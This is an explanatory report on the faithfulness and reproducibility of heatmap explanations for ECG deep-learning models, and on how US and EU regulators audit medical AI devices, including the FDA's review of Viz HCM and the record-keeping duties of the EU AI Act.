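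*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) applied a version of this to 160 heartbeats. Its developers disrupted the feature that each explanation cited (the width of the QRS complex, the P wave or the regularity of the beats) and measured how often the model still classified the beat correctly. They concluded that the explanations were at least partly faithful. The objections to deletion apply here too. Distorting a QRS complex could mislead almost any model, whatever its explanation cited, so the drop in accuracy is evidence of faithfulness only if disrupting features that the explanation didn't cite lowers accuracy less.

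An explanation that does not reflect what the model used can still be useful if the reader checks it. If it cites a deep Q wave, for example, a doctor can look for one on the ECG whether or not the model used it. This works only for diagnoses with accepted signs.

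## What researchers need to reproduce an explanation

A doctor can check a cited Q wave by looking at the trace, but a researcher who doubts a published heatmap has to produce it again with the same network, recording and settings. If the new heatmap looks different, researchers need a full record of the original work to tell whether the first team made a mistake or the second team used a different setting.

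### Three meanings of reproducing a heatmap

Researchers use the word "reproducible" for three different results.

| | What stays the same | What changes | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Network, ECG, code and settings | The occasion, and perhaps the computer | The calculation is repeatable |
| Regenerating the heatmap independently | Network, ECG and stated settings | The code, which a second team writes from the description | The description is complete enough to follow |
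| Finding the same pattern again | The question and the method | The patients, or the network after retraining | The pattern is not peculiar to one dataset or training run |

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes three levels at which two results can match. Suppose two teams study a network that detects atrial fibrillation. If their heatmaps contain the same scores, they have reproduced the outcome. If the scores differ but the same analysis still applies, for example because both heatmaps mostly highlight the P wave, they have reproduced the analysis. If they analyse the network differently but both conclude that it uses P waves, they have reproduced only the interpretation.

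Researchers are more likely to reproduce a result when they have all the original code and data, but rerunning them is a weaker test of the finding. Semmelrock and colleagues point out that this can repeat any errors in either. Writing new code and using other data is harder, but success is better evidence that the finding holds generally.

Even rerunning the same code can give a different result. Most neural networks run on graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once, and the order in which these finish can slightly change how the result is rounded. In one comparison that Semmelrock and colleagues cite, the same algorithm performed differently in two popular software libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, although the researchers had fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random numbers. Another team made six image networks fully repeatable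 by replacing the unpredictable operations, but the programs then took longer to run.

Retraining makes a much larger difference. For each diagnosis, Arends and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, then compared the networks' heatmaps of the same ECGs. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, and as low as 0.29 for one. Even for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, the average across methods was only 0.57. Some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the methods, since two equally accurate networks can learn to use different parts of the trace. Either way, a heatmap from a single training run is weak evidence about how a disease appears on an ECG.

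It is harder to judge whether a finding repeats in new patients. Maurer's *Gö-VIP- 37* presents xGNN4MI, an open-source system from Göttingen that uses graph neural networks, which explicitly represent the ECG leads and the connections between them. The developers trained a network on PTB-XL to locate heart attacks and averaged its explanations over many patients. Leads V1 to V3 scored highly for attacks affecting the front wall of the heart, and lead III was among the most important for the lower wall. Both patterns reappeared in SHIP, a separate population study in north-eastern Germany.

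However, the network worked less well in SHIP, where it recognised only 32% of the normal ECGs. The developers had explained only correct predictions, so the averages left out all the healthy people whom the network wrongly placed in a heart attack category. The matching patterns therefore describe only the network's correct predictions in the new population, not its many false alarms.

A second set of recordings may also come from the same patients as the first. Hutchinson and colleagues compared heatmaps from ordinary and coloured ECG images at two visits several years apart. For seven of eight methods, the effect of colour on how well the heatmap matched the QT region differed by no more than 0.02 between visits. In one place, they describe the second visit as involving largely the same participants and warn against treating it as an independent replication. Elsewhere, they say the participants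 were different and call the agreement between visits their strongest evidence. If most participants were the same, the agreement mainly shows that the measurements are stable over time.

### Settings that change a heatmap

Even with the same patient, ECG and network, researchers can get different heatmaps by changing any of the following.

| Setting | How it can affect the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Sampling rate | If the network expects 250 samples per second and receives 500, every interval appears twice as long |
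| Lead order | If the file lists aVF before aVL and the network expects the reverse, the network processes each lead as if it were the other |
| Filtering | A filter that removes noise can also smooth a notch in the QRS complex or distort the ST segment |
| Layer | Grad-CAM produces a coarser heatmap from a later layer of the network |
| Baseline | Some methods score the ECG by comparing it with a reference trace, so a different reference gives different scores |
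| Random seed | SmoothGrad adds random noise to the ECG, and some SHAP methods test random combinations of inputs |
| Colour scale | If the highest score on each ECG always gets the strongest colour, weak evidence looks as vivid as strong evidence |

The choice of layer can greatly affect a Grad-CAM heatmap. Many networks repeatedly halve the length of the signal. After five halvings, each remaining value stands for 32 of the original samples, or 128 ms at 250 samples per second. A normal QRS complex is shorter than 128 ms, so a heatmap from that layer can't separate its parts.

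The baseline can even reverse the ranking of two parts of the trace. Integrated gradients, one of the most widely used methods, moves in small steps from the baseline to the patient's ECG and records the gradient at each step. The score for a point is

score = (patient's voltage − baseline voltage) × average gradient along the way

The scores add up to the network's output for the patient's ECG minus its output for the baseline. The invented example below compares two baselines, a flat line and an average healthy heartbeat.

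| | Patient's voltage | Average gradient per mV | Healthy beat's voltage | Score against a flat line | Score against the healthy beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R peak | 1.2 mV | 0.1 | 1.1 mV | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Point in the ST segment | 0.1 mV | 0.8 | 0 mV | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For simplicity, the example assumes the same gradient along both paths. The R peak scores higher against a flat line, and the ST segment scores higher against a healthy beat. Both calculations are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines. A paper that reports only "integrated gradients" therefore doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce its heatmap. Hutchinson and colleagues do state their baseline, a blurred version of the waveform.

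Researchers often process the scores further before showing them. Arends and colleagues smoothed their heatmaps over 31 samples, or 62 ms, before comparing them. For methods with adjustable settings, they changed the settings until further changes had no visible effect, and they reported the final values in a supplement. They acknowledge that there are no objective rules for these choices.

### How ExECG manages the settings

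Jang and Jo released ExECG in May 2026 partly because studies used different procedures to explain ECG models and reported them in different ways. The toolkit divides the work into three stages.

**Wrapper** connects a network to the toolkit. It takes ECGs in a standard array of shape (*B*, *L*, *T*), where *B* is the number of recordings, *L* the number of leads and *T* the number of samples per lead. For example, one ten-second, 12-lead recording at 250 samples per second has the shape (1, 12, 2500). If a network needs the samples before the leads, the user supplies a short function that swaps them. Wrapper also fixes the lead order and sampling rate, converts the network's raw outputs into a standard form, and retrieves values and gradients from inside the network.

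A network with two outputs produces one raw score for atrial fibrillation and another for its absence. The predicted probability of atrial fibrillation depends on the difference between the two scores. A heatmap for the probability can therefore differ from a heatmap for the raw atrial fibrillation score, even when both use the same method.

**Explainer** calculates the explanation and lets users switch between six attribution methods, a counterfactual generator and TCAV without rewriting the rest of their code. Users specify the layer for Grad-CAM, the desired output for a counterfactual, and the concepts and layers for TCAV. The toolkit includes a generative model for making counterfactuals and a collection of labelled ECGs for testing concepts, so different teams can start from the same materials.

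**Visualizer** can draw the result as a heatmap, a counterfactual laid over the original trace, a chart of concept scores or a combined twelve-lead page. The user sets the colours and the number of samples to average. A paper has to report this number with the sampling rate, because the same number of samples covers half as much time at 500 samples per second as at 250.

Jang and Jo say that ExECG also manages random seeds and other conditions so that users can regenerate an explanation exactly. The examples in their paper don't set a seed, and the paper doesn't state which baseline they used for integrated gradients. Their released code and models may supply both. They trained their networks on public ECGs, so other researchers can try to repeat the work. But they report no test in which another team regenerated an explanation or two runs gave the same scores.

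One of the paper's examples shows why this kind of test is useful. In the potassium demonstration, the text reports that the counterfactual raised the network's prediction from 0.005 to 0.5395, while the caption of the matching figure gives 0.33 and 0.60. The paper gives the unit as milliequivalents per litre, but a normal potassium level is roughly 3.5 to 5, so neither pair can be in that unit. The numbers are probably on a converted scale that the paper doesn't describe. Someone repeating the calculation would not know which result to aim for.

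### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

In their main demonstration, Jang and Jo applied all six attribution methods to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, using one lead of one ECG. Saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the region of the P wave. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, highlighted other places. Jang and Jo infer that the network relies on P waves because four of the methods agreed.

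This evidence is weaker than a four-to-two split suggests, because the four methods form two related pairs. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps, so it should usually agree with the plain saliency map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by the result of another method, guided backpropagation, so it can't highlight a region that Grad-CAM leaves blank. The agreement that matters is therefore between the pairs, not within them.

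Each pair has also shown weaknesses in other tests. Saliency and SmoothGrad did not fully pass Arends and colleagues' randomisation test, but in the same researchers' deletion test both identified points the networks relied on. Disturbing the 30% of points that SmoothGrad scored highest reduced the networks' average AUC to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Disturbing those that saliency scored highest reduced it to about 0.65. With Grad-CAM it fell only to 0.92, so Grad-CAM had mostly marked points the networks did not need. These networks worked on single averaged beats, and Grad-CAM may do better on the ten-second recordings that Jang and Jo used.

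The other two methods disagree, but that isn't strong evidence against the P wave either. Gumpfer and colleagues found that integrated gradients tends to favour tall waves, and the P wave is small.

The counterfactual is more direct because it shows how the network's output responds to a changed ECG. However, it altered the P waves, beat spacing and wave heights together, so nobody can tell how much the P waves contributed to the higher probability. The high concept score for atrial fibrillation doesn't help much, because a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation should respond to examples of it, whichever sign the network uses.

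A better test would change one feature at a time. A researcher could remove the P waves from an ECG without changing the spacing of the beats, then restore them and change only the spacing, and repeat this on several hundred ECGs. If removing the P waves raised the probability much more than changing the spacing did, the inference would be well supported. ExECG could provide some of the tools for that experiment.

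Jang and Jo both work for Medical AI, a Seoul company that develops AI for ECGs, so they have a commercial interest in a tool that makes such products easier to explain. They acknowledge that their evaluation was limited and that other tasks, datasets and kinds of network still need testing. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* reports some of this work for the counterfactual method, describing its use with eight networks, six of which estimated numerical values, including wave heights and the intervals between waves.

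### General tools and ECG tools

Researchers can already produce many ECG explanations without ExECG. The table summarises the main alternatives, and the limits it lists for the first four come from Jang and Jo.

| Tool | What it offers | Main limit for ECG research |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Many attribution methods, plus concept scores, for PyTorch networks | Users must collect their own ECG concepts |
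| SHAP | Contributions based on Shapley values | It covers only this family of explanations |
| OmniXAI | Several families of explanation through one interface | It mainly supports tables and images |
| ECGxAI | Explanations for FactorECG | It is hard to use with other models |
| xGNN4MI | A complete open-source procedure for graph neural networks | It is specific to that kind of network |

Captum is also useful for ECGs. Arends and colleagues used it for all 12 of their attribution methods, and Hutchinson and colleagues used it for eight. For a researcher who only wants a heatmap, ExECG's main advantages are its fixed input format and ECG layout. It adds more for counterfactuals and concept scores, which require a generator or labelled examples that general tools don't supply.

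Like ExECG, the explanation library SignXAI2 is a general tool that supports ECGs. Its tutorial *ECG Time Series* shows how to explain networks built in either PyTorch or TensorFlow. No study has given both tools the same network and ECG to check whether they return the same scores. This simple experiment could reveal differences in default settings that users don't notice.

### Missing code, private data and closed models

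A toolkit can't help if researchers don't share what they put into it. Semmelrock and colleagues report that only about a third of researchers share their data and even fewer share their code. In radiomics, which extracts measurements from medical scans, only 16 of 257 publications in one review shared data or used public datasets. The xGNN4MI team looked at leading earlier papers on graph networks for ECGs and found that none had complete public source code. Arends and colleagues say their code is public, but their article has a placeholder where the web address should be.

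Researchers also gain little from making their work reproducible, and preparing code for others to use takes time. Hekler and Buettner (2026) argue in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that the pressure to publish quickly favours headlines about AI outperforming doctors over slow tests in several hospitals. Journal requirements can help. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of 943 biomedical articles in which mandatory checklists increased the reporting of essential methods by 65%.

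Many studies also don't define what a second team should try to reproduce. Gumpfer and colleagues say that most studies either leave out a thorough evaluation or judge a few examples by eye. If a paper's only result is that a heatmap "looks plausible", a second team has no number to compare with its own.

Patient privacy is a more legitimate obstacle. Arends and colleagues could not release the hospital ECGs they used, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues name privacy limits as one reason the field struggles with reproducibility. Semmelrock and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce the problem:

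- Removing personal details makes sharing safer, but removing too much makes the data less useful, and removing too little may let someone identify the patients.
- Artificial patients can stand in for real ones, if the artificial data keep the relevant patterns.
- Federated learning trains a shared network across hospitals while each hospital keeps its own data.

For a single heatmap, researchers could publish one artificial or public ECG with the scores their code produces for it. Others could then check that they had installed and run the code correctly. They still couldn't check claims about patients whose data are private, but the hospital holding those data could let an outside team submit code and see only the combined results. This check would depend on the hospital running the code as agreed.

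Outside researchers cannot reproduce saliency maps, Grad-CAM or TCAV on a closed commercial model that returns only a probability. Saliency maps need the network's gradients, and Grad-CAM and TCAV also need values from its inner layers. Researchers could still cover parts of an ECG and record how the probability changes, if the company allowed thousands of queries and did not update the model partway through. Often there is no explanation to reproduce, because most diagnostic AI systems in use give only a result or a risk score, according to Hekler and Buettner.

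### A minimal record for one heatmap

Semmelrock and colleagues cite a list of seven items that researchers should publish so that others can repeat a machine learning experiment: the hypothesis, the prediction method, its source code, the hardware, the software dependencies, the experimental set-up and the code for the experiment. Reproducing a single heatmap requires a narrower but more detailed record. The record below is for an invented heatmap that explains a prediction of atrial fibrillation.

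| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Recording | PTB-XL version 1.0.3, with the record number and the part of the recording used |
| Input | Twelve leads in a stated order, 2,500 samples each at 250 per second, in millivolts, with any filtering, resampling or rescaling |
| Network | The code and parameter file, with a checksum (a short code that reveals whether a file has changed) |
| Output explained | Probability of atrial fibrillation, 0.9512 |
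| Method | Integrated gradients in 50 steps from a flat line at 0 mV |
| Random seed and layer | Not needed for this method |
| Processing of the scores | Positive and negative scores kept, no smoothing, averages over 25 samples |
| Colours | Name of the colour scale and the scores at its two ends, the same for every lead |
| Computer | Versions of all software, type of processor and any settings that make calculations repeatable |
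| Expected result | A file of all 30,000 scores before averaging, and the largest difference that counts as a match |

An outside researcher could use this record to find the source of a mismatch, starting with the probability. If it isn't 0.9512, the problem lies in the recording, the input, the network or the computer. If the probability matches but the scores don't, the explanation method is the likely cause. If the scores match but the picture looks different, someone has processed or coloured the scores differently.

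Researchers need the file of scores because they can't recover exact values from a printed heatmap, and two heatmaps can look the same after averaging even though their scores differ. The acceptable difference between the original and reproduced scores should be small enough to catch a wrong setting but large enough to allow for rounding on another processor.

The record leaves out the training data because explaining a finished network doesn't require them. The second team would need them to retrain the network and see whether the pattern returns. The record also omits the researchers' reason for choosing this ECG. If they made 100 heatmaps and published the most convincing one, the second team could reproduce it perfectly and still get a false impression of the network. A paper that uses the heatmap as evidence should therefore explain how the researchers selected it and report results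 for the whole set. Arends and colleagues warn that explanations of individual predictions are prone to such cherry-picking.

### When everyone reproduces the same error

The main objection to a standard procedure is that it can spread a mistake. If a popular toolkit used a flat baseline by default, many teams would publish heatmaps that favoured tall waves. Readers might take the agreement between these results as independent confirmation, even though the same default had biased all of them.

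Hutchinson and colleagues show that an explanation method's faults can be reproducible. In their faithfulness test, Grad-CAM's median score was 0.003 at both visits, so its heatmaps contained almost no information about what the network was using and were of no use.

A more misleading pattern also appeared at both visits. With every method, heatmaps from the network trained on coloured ECGs scored higher for faithfulness than those from the other network. With guided backpropagation, for instance, the medians were 0.62 and −0.12 at the first visit and 0.69 and −0.16 at the second. But the network trained on coloured ECGs also detected far more of the dangerous heartbeats, and heatmaps scored higher when the network had detected the danger, so the difference in scores does not show that colour made the explanations more faithful. When the researchers compared only the 20 beats that both networks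 had classified correctly, the advantage disappeared, and with three methods it reversed.

When teams share code, one person who finds a fault can correct it for everyone. When each team writes its own program, they are less likely to share the same faults, but the faults are harder to find. A sensible compromise is to use a standard procedure for routine comparisons and have at least one team rewrite the method from its description. Researchers should also test both versions on cases with a known answer, such as a planted artefact, because two programs can follow the same formula correctly even when the formula is wrong for the task.

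## What regulators need to audit a medical AI device

Regulators audit a medical AI device to check whether its manufacturer built, tested and updated it as the rules require. They rarely rerun the manufacturer's calculations. In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks it against a procedure or standard that existed beforehand, using records made at the time of the work. A device is auditable if its manufacturer has kept enough records for such a check.

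Suppose a manufacturer claims that its ECG device detects 70% of patients with a certain disease. If only the manufacturer has examined the results, the claim has had no independent check. If nobody decided in advance how many patients to test, the manufacturer may have stopped testing when the figure looked good. If the manufacturer has since replaced the software and deleted the old version, an auditor can't tell whether the figure describes the device that hospitals now use.

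### Audits and explanations

Regulators can audit a medical AI device without an explanation of any single output. Suppose a device reads ECGs and reports only "suspected weak ventricle". If its manufacturer has kept a copy of the network it tested, the test ECGs, the pass mark it set beforehand and every result, an inspector could rerun the test and confirm the claimed accuracy.

A device that explains every output can still be impossible to audit. For example, an app might overlay a heatmap on each ECG, but its developer retrains the network every month, keeps no old versions and never recorded which ECGs it used for testing. If a doctor complains in June about a heatmap from March, the developer can't regenerate it, because it hasn't kept even the minimum records that researchers need to reproduce a heatmap.

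An auditor could also examine the explanation method. The manufacturer would have to name the method and its settings, test the heatmaps against a stated criterion and keep the results. Choosing the criterion is difficult because researchers disagree about how to measure whether a heatmap is faithful. A manufacturer might therefore choose an easier one, such as producing the same heatmap whenever the device receives the same ECG. A method that always coloured the tallest wave would pass that test even if the wave had no effect on the device's output.

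### Where the claim about regulators comes from

Jang and Jo write that regulators expect "auditable, consistent procedures" so that others can verify results across evaluations. Their paper is about an explanation toolkit, so readers will probably take this to mean procedures for producing explanations. For this claim they cite Kundu's article, which argues that medical AI must be explainable, and a count of approved devices. Neither publication comes from a regulator.

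In *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) searched official databases, news articles and company websites. They found 222 AI devices that the FDA authorised between January 2015 and March 2020, and 240 that received the CE mark, which devices need for sale in Europe. Of the 124 devices on both lists, 80 reached the European market first. In the United States, 204 of the 222 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer compares its device with one or more already on sale. Only three went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

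Muehlematter and colleagues show how little outsiders could learn about approvals. Europe had no complete public register of devices. Private organisations called notified bodies assessed most devices there, but the 85 of 240 devices in the lowest risk class needed no outside assessment. The EU has since replaced its device law, and the new one puts more software into classes that require assessment by a notified body. The paper neither describes nor recommends a procedure for auditing explanations.

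The FDA published documents on its devices, but Muehlematter and colleagues found them vague. The published statement for SnoreSounds, a program for evaluating snoring, did not mention AI, so their search of FDA records missed it and they found it through a news database. They recommend more transparency about how regulators approve devices. Their findings are a good argument for approvals that outsiders can audit, whether or not the device explains its outputs.

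### How the FDA reviewed one ECG device

The rules are a better guide to what regulators expect. Viz HCM, made by Viz.ai, analyses routine ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. If it finds any, it notifies a doctor, who can view the ECG on their phone and then decides whether to order further tests.

Viz.ai applied to the FDA in January 2023 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA granted the request and published a summary of its decision, *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*. The decision created a new category, cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software, and set "special controls" that every device in the category must meet.

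| What the special controls require | What the FDA reports for Viz HCM |
|---|---|
| A test on representative patients, independent of the training data, from at least three geographically diverse sites | 3,196 ECGs from three hospitals, 291 of them from patients with HCM |
| Accuracy overall and in subgroups | Analyses by hospital, ECG machine, sex, age, race, ethnicity and type of HCM |
| Software documentation | A description of the model, its inputs and outputs and the patients it suits, plus tests with different ECG machines |
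| A study of whether users might misinterpret the output | 16 cardiologists in two scenarios |
| Labelling | Test results, patient demographics, limitations, warnings and advice on follow-up |

None of these controls requires a heatmap, a counterfactual or any other explanation of a single output. The closest requirements are the description of the model and the guidance on interpreting results, which tells doctors what to do with a notification. The FDA listed over-reliance as a risk, but it addressed this with labelling and a user study. All 16 users understood that they should not use the notification as a diagnosis. The agency does not report whether any of them saw a wrong notification, the situation that caused problems in the experiments on over-reliance. It publishes only a summary, so Viz.ai may have submitted more than the controls required.

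The summary contains enough numbers for an outsider to do a small audit. Adding up the results from the three hospitals gives this table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with HCM | 199 | 92 | 291 |
| Patients without HCM | 25 | 2,880 | 2,905 |

The device therefore found 199 of 291 cases, or 68.4%, and correctly cleared 2,880 of 2,905 other patients, or 99.1%. Both figures match those the FDA reports. The test set contained far more HCM than a hospital would normally see, so the agency also estimated how many notifications would be correct if two patients in 1,000 had the disease:

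share correct = (0.684 × 0.002) / (0.684 × 0.002 + 0.0086 × 0.998) ≈ 13.7%

About 14 of every 100 notifications would be correct. The FDA accepted this rate because hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is hard to diagnose and follow-up tests carry little risk.

The results are less even across subgroups. The device found 75.0% of cases in men but 61.2% in women. A simple statistical test on the published counts suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 times, although an auditor who compares many subgroups should expect an occasional large gap by chance. The device found 57.5% of cases at the Salem hospital and 73.9% at the best of the three hospitals.

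Some groups had too few patients for a precise estimate of the device's performance. The device detected HCM in all seven Hispanic patients who had it, but the FDA gives a 95% confidence interval of 59.6% to 105%. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the formula did not suit such a small group. The lower limit is more informative, because it shows that the true rate could be as low as about 60%.

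An outsider can also question the standard the device was held to. The special controls require geographically diverse sites but do not define the term, and all three hospitals are in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem. The reference diagnosis also has weaknesses, because one cardiologist reviewed each patient's records and a second checked only 60 cases. The FDA mentions that reviewers used the Cornell or Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which are rules for recognising a thickened ventricle from ECG voltages. If those voltages helped decide who had HCM, that diagnosis was not fully independent of the ECG the device reads. Some patients in the comparison group had no scan, so a few apparent false alarms may have been undiagnosed cases.

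A heatmap would not have revealed any of these problems, but it might reveal others, such as a shortcut that worked at all three hospitals. A manufacturer could look for such a shortcut by combining explanations across many patients, as Wagner and colleagues did. The special controls neither require nor prohibit this.

The same regulation now covers software for several other heart conditions. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, an entry in a commercial database of FDA rules, lists software that detects low ejection fraction, pulmonary hypertension and cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart), and software that predicts the risk of atrial fibrillation. Five of the devices are for low ejection fraction. The US controls rely on tested accuracy, warnings and a study of users, even for low ejection fraction and future atrial fibrillation, which doctors can't check by eye.

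### Changing the software after authorisation

An audit covers one version of a device, but manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain the network. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new application. To avoid this, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan must set out the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

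A plan for updating an ECG network might allow retraining on recordings from a new brand of machine. The manufacturer could promise to test every new version on the same 3,000 stored ECGs, which it never uses for training. It would release a version only if the network found at least 65% of cases in both men and women and flagged no more than 1% of healthy patients. An auditor could then check every release against those limits.

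A plan like this covers accuracy but not explanations. Arends and colleagues found that retraining can change heatmaps even when accuracy stays high. A retrained device could therefore meet every limit in its plan while highlighting a different part of the same patient's ECG, and doctors used to the old heatmaps would have no warning. A manufacturer that shows heatmaps could add a limit on how much they may change. Regulators could then audit the explanation procedure, though this would not show that the old or new heatmaps were faithful.

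The FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plan in 2020, years before Congress formally gave it the power to do so, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, described in the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and a further final version in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025). The official name of one category of radiology software refers to such a plan, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026).

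Anyone can look up whether a device has an authorised plan. The FDA's public entry for the CorVista System, which looks for coronary artery disease under the same regulation as Viz HCM, shows that it has none. The entry does not list later software versions, so even when a plan exists, an outsider needs the manufacturer's records to find out what has changed.

Broader guidance on AI devices has moved more slowly. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft that covers devices from design to monitoring after sale. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it recommends that applications include a description of the device, evidence of its performance and a plan for managing risks. It also encourages labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits. This information describes the device in general and need not include a reason for any particular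 output.

The draft is not binding, so an auditor can't hold manufacturers to it, though they can use it to guess what reviewers will ask for. In July 2026 the FDA's website still marked it "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on its B-list, which is guidance the agency would publish "as resources permit" in the fiscal year ending in September 2026.

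### Devices that generate text

Generative AI makes audits harder because its output can vary. A language model might describe the same ECG in different words each time and make a mistake in only one version. No device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive reported on the FDA's plans in 2026. In August of that year, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for advice on how to regulate such devices. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy.

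*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) outlines the 26 questions and the ideas behind them. The FDA would judge risk on two scales. One measures how much the software does by itself, from offering information to acting without supervision. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that summarises an ECG for a cardiologist would rank low on the first scale, and one that changed a patient's drug dose by itself would rank high on both.

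The FDA is also considering a "competency-based" evaluation modelled on medical training. The device would first go through a standard set of tests, much like a written examination. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, such as with past patients, actors playing patients, or in "shadow" use, where the device runs in a hospital without affecting care. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer might repeat the tests and have clinicians review samples of the output. In the accounts by Lenz and Covington, none of these checks involves explaining an individual output.

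Lenz points out that a manufacturer has to set its pass marks before testing, but the FDA does not discuss how to derive them for a device that can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a device summarises each of 1,000 ECGs ten times. The manufacturer could count an ECG as correct only if all ten summaries are accurate, count it as correct if most of them are, or score all 10,000 summaries separately. The same device would get three different scores. An auditor can interpret a score only if the manufacturer chose the rule before seeing the results.

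Many of these devices will also depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update at any time. Covington explains that the device manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished product. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and that device manufacturers could, with the developer's permission, refer to those files in their applications. This could give the regulator details that developers won't share with competitors or the public. The files alone would not show when a model had changed, so the FDA also asks how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect updates.

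The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects that reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also rejects broad judgements of "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case is urgent.

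The Chamber represents device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, who have an interest in narrower tests. Its point about tasks is still useful for auditing, because an auditor can set a clear pass mark for a task but not for "competence". But doctors may ask a generative device to do things that nobody tested. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools. Developers hold most of the records an auditor would need, although their evaluations would still need an outside check.

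### Records under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out record-keeping duties in more detail than the American special controls do. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The examples in the table are illustrations for an ECG device, not quotations from the law.

| Provision | What the manufacturer must do | Example |
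|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | Reasons for the main design choices, the origin and labelling of the training ECGs, planned changes, and signed and dated test reports |
| Article 12 | Design the system to record events automatically | The time, software version, any signal-quality warning and the output for each ECG |
| Article 17 | Run a quality management system with written procedures | Who approves a retrained network, and how staff report a serious incident |
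| Article 18 | Keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market | The file on a version that hospitals no longer use |

Device law already requires manufacturers to have a technical file and a quality management system. The AI Act lets them combine its technical documentation with that file and build its quality procedures into their existing system. Smaller companies may provide the AI Act documentation in a simplified form.

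The logging duty is less specific than the documentation duty. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the device after sale and check how it is operating, but it does not list what a medical device has to record. Manufacturers also do not have to keep logs for as long as the technical file. Article 19 requires them to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise.

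This difference could matter in an investigation. Suppose a patient dies in 2032 and the family asks why an ECG device gave a reassuring result in 2029. The technical file would show how the manufacturer designed and tested the device. But if the manufacturer and the hospital had deleted the log after six months, and the patient's record contained only the word "normal", nobody could establish which version had read the ECG or whether it had warned of a poor signal. Rules on medical records may require the hospital to keep more, but a manufacturer that wants its device to be auditable would be wise to keep logs for longer than the minimum.

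The AI Act also comes closer than the FDA's controls to requiring explanations. Annex IV requires manufacturers to document the system's general logic, what it was designed to optimise, and an assessment of the human oversight measures. These include technical measures that help users interpret the output, which fall under manufacturers' separate duties to users. If a manufacturer relies on a heatmap for this purpose, it has to document the heatmap, and a notified body can ask for evidence that it works. But Annex IV names no explanation method and sets no standard for faithfulness, so a manufacturer might meet the same requirement with a confidence score and clear instructions.

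Regulators in the United States and Europe expect auditable procedures for developing, testing and updating a medical AI device. They expect such procedures for explanations only where the manufacturer makes explanations part of the device or its safety case.

The public gets less information in Europe. Authorities and notified bodies can examine the technical documentation, but the AI Act does not require manufacturers to publish it. Device law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Anyone can recalculate the accuracy of Viz HCM from official figures, but a researcher might find none for an ECG program in a lower risk class in Europe.

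### When the European duties apply

Manufacturers argued for two years over whether the AI Act's high-risk rules also applied to their devices, which device law already regulated. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote that the political agreement of May 2026 on changes to the Act had settled the question, and that the high-risk rules did apply. The changes became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

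The regulation postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then must meet these duties only if their design later changes significantly. An ECG device launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without the logs that Article 12 requires, as long as its design did not change significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to put off improvements, and auditors need to know what counts as a significant change. Under the Act, changes that a manufacturer planned and documented in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which is similar to how the FDA's change plans work.

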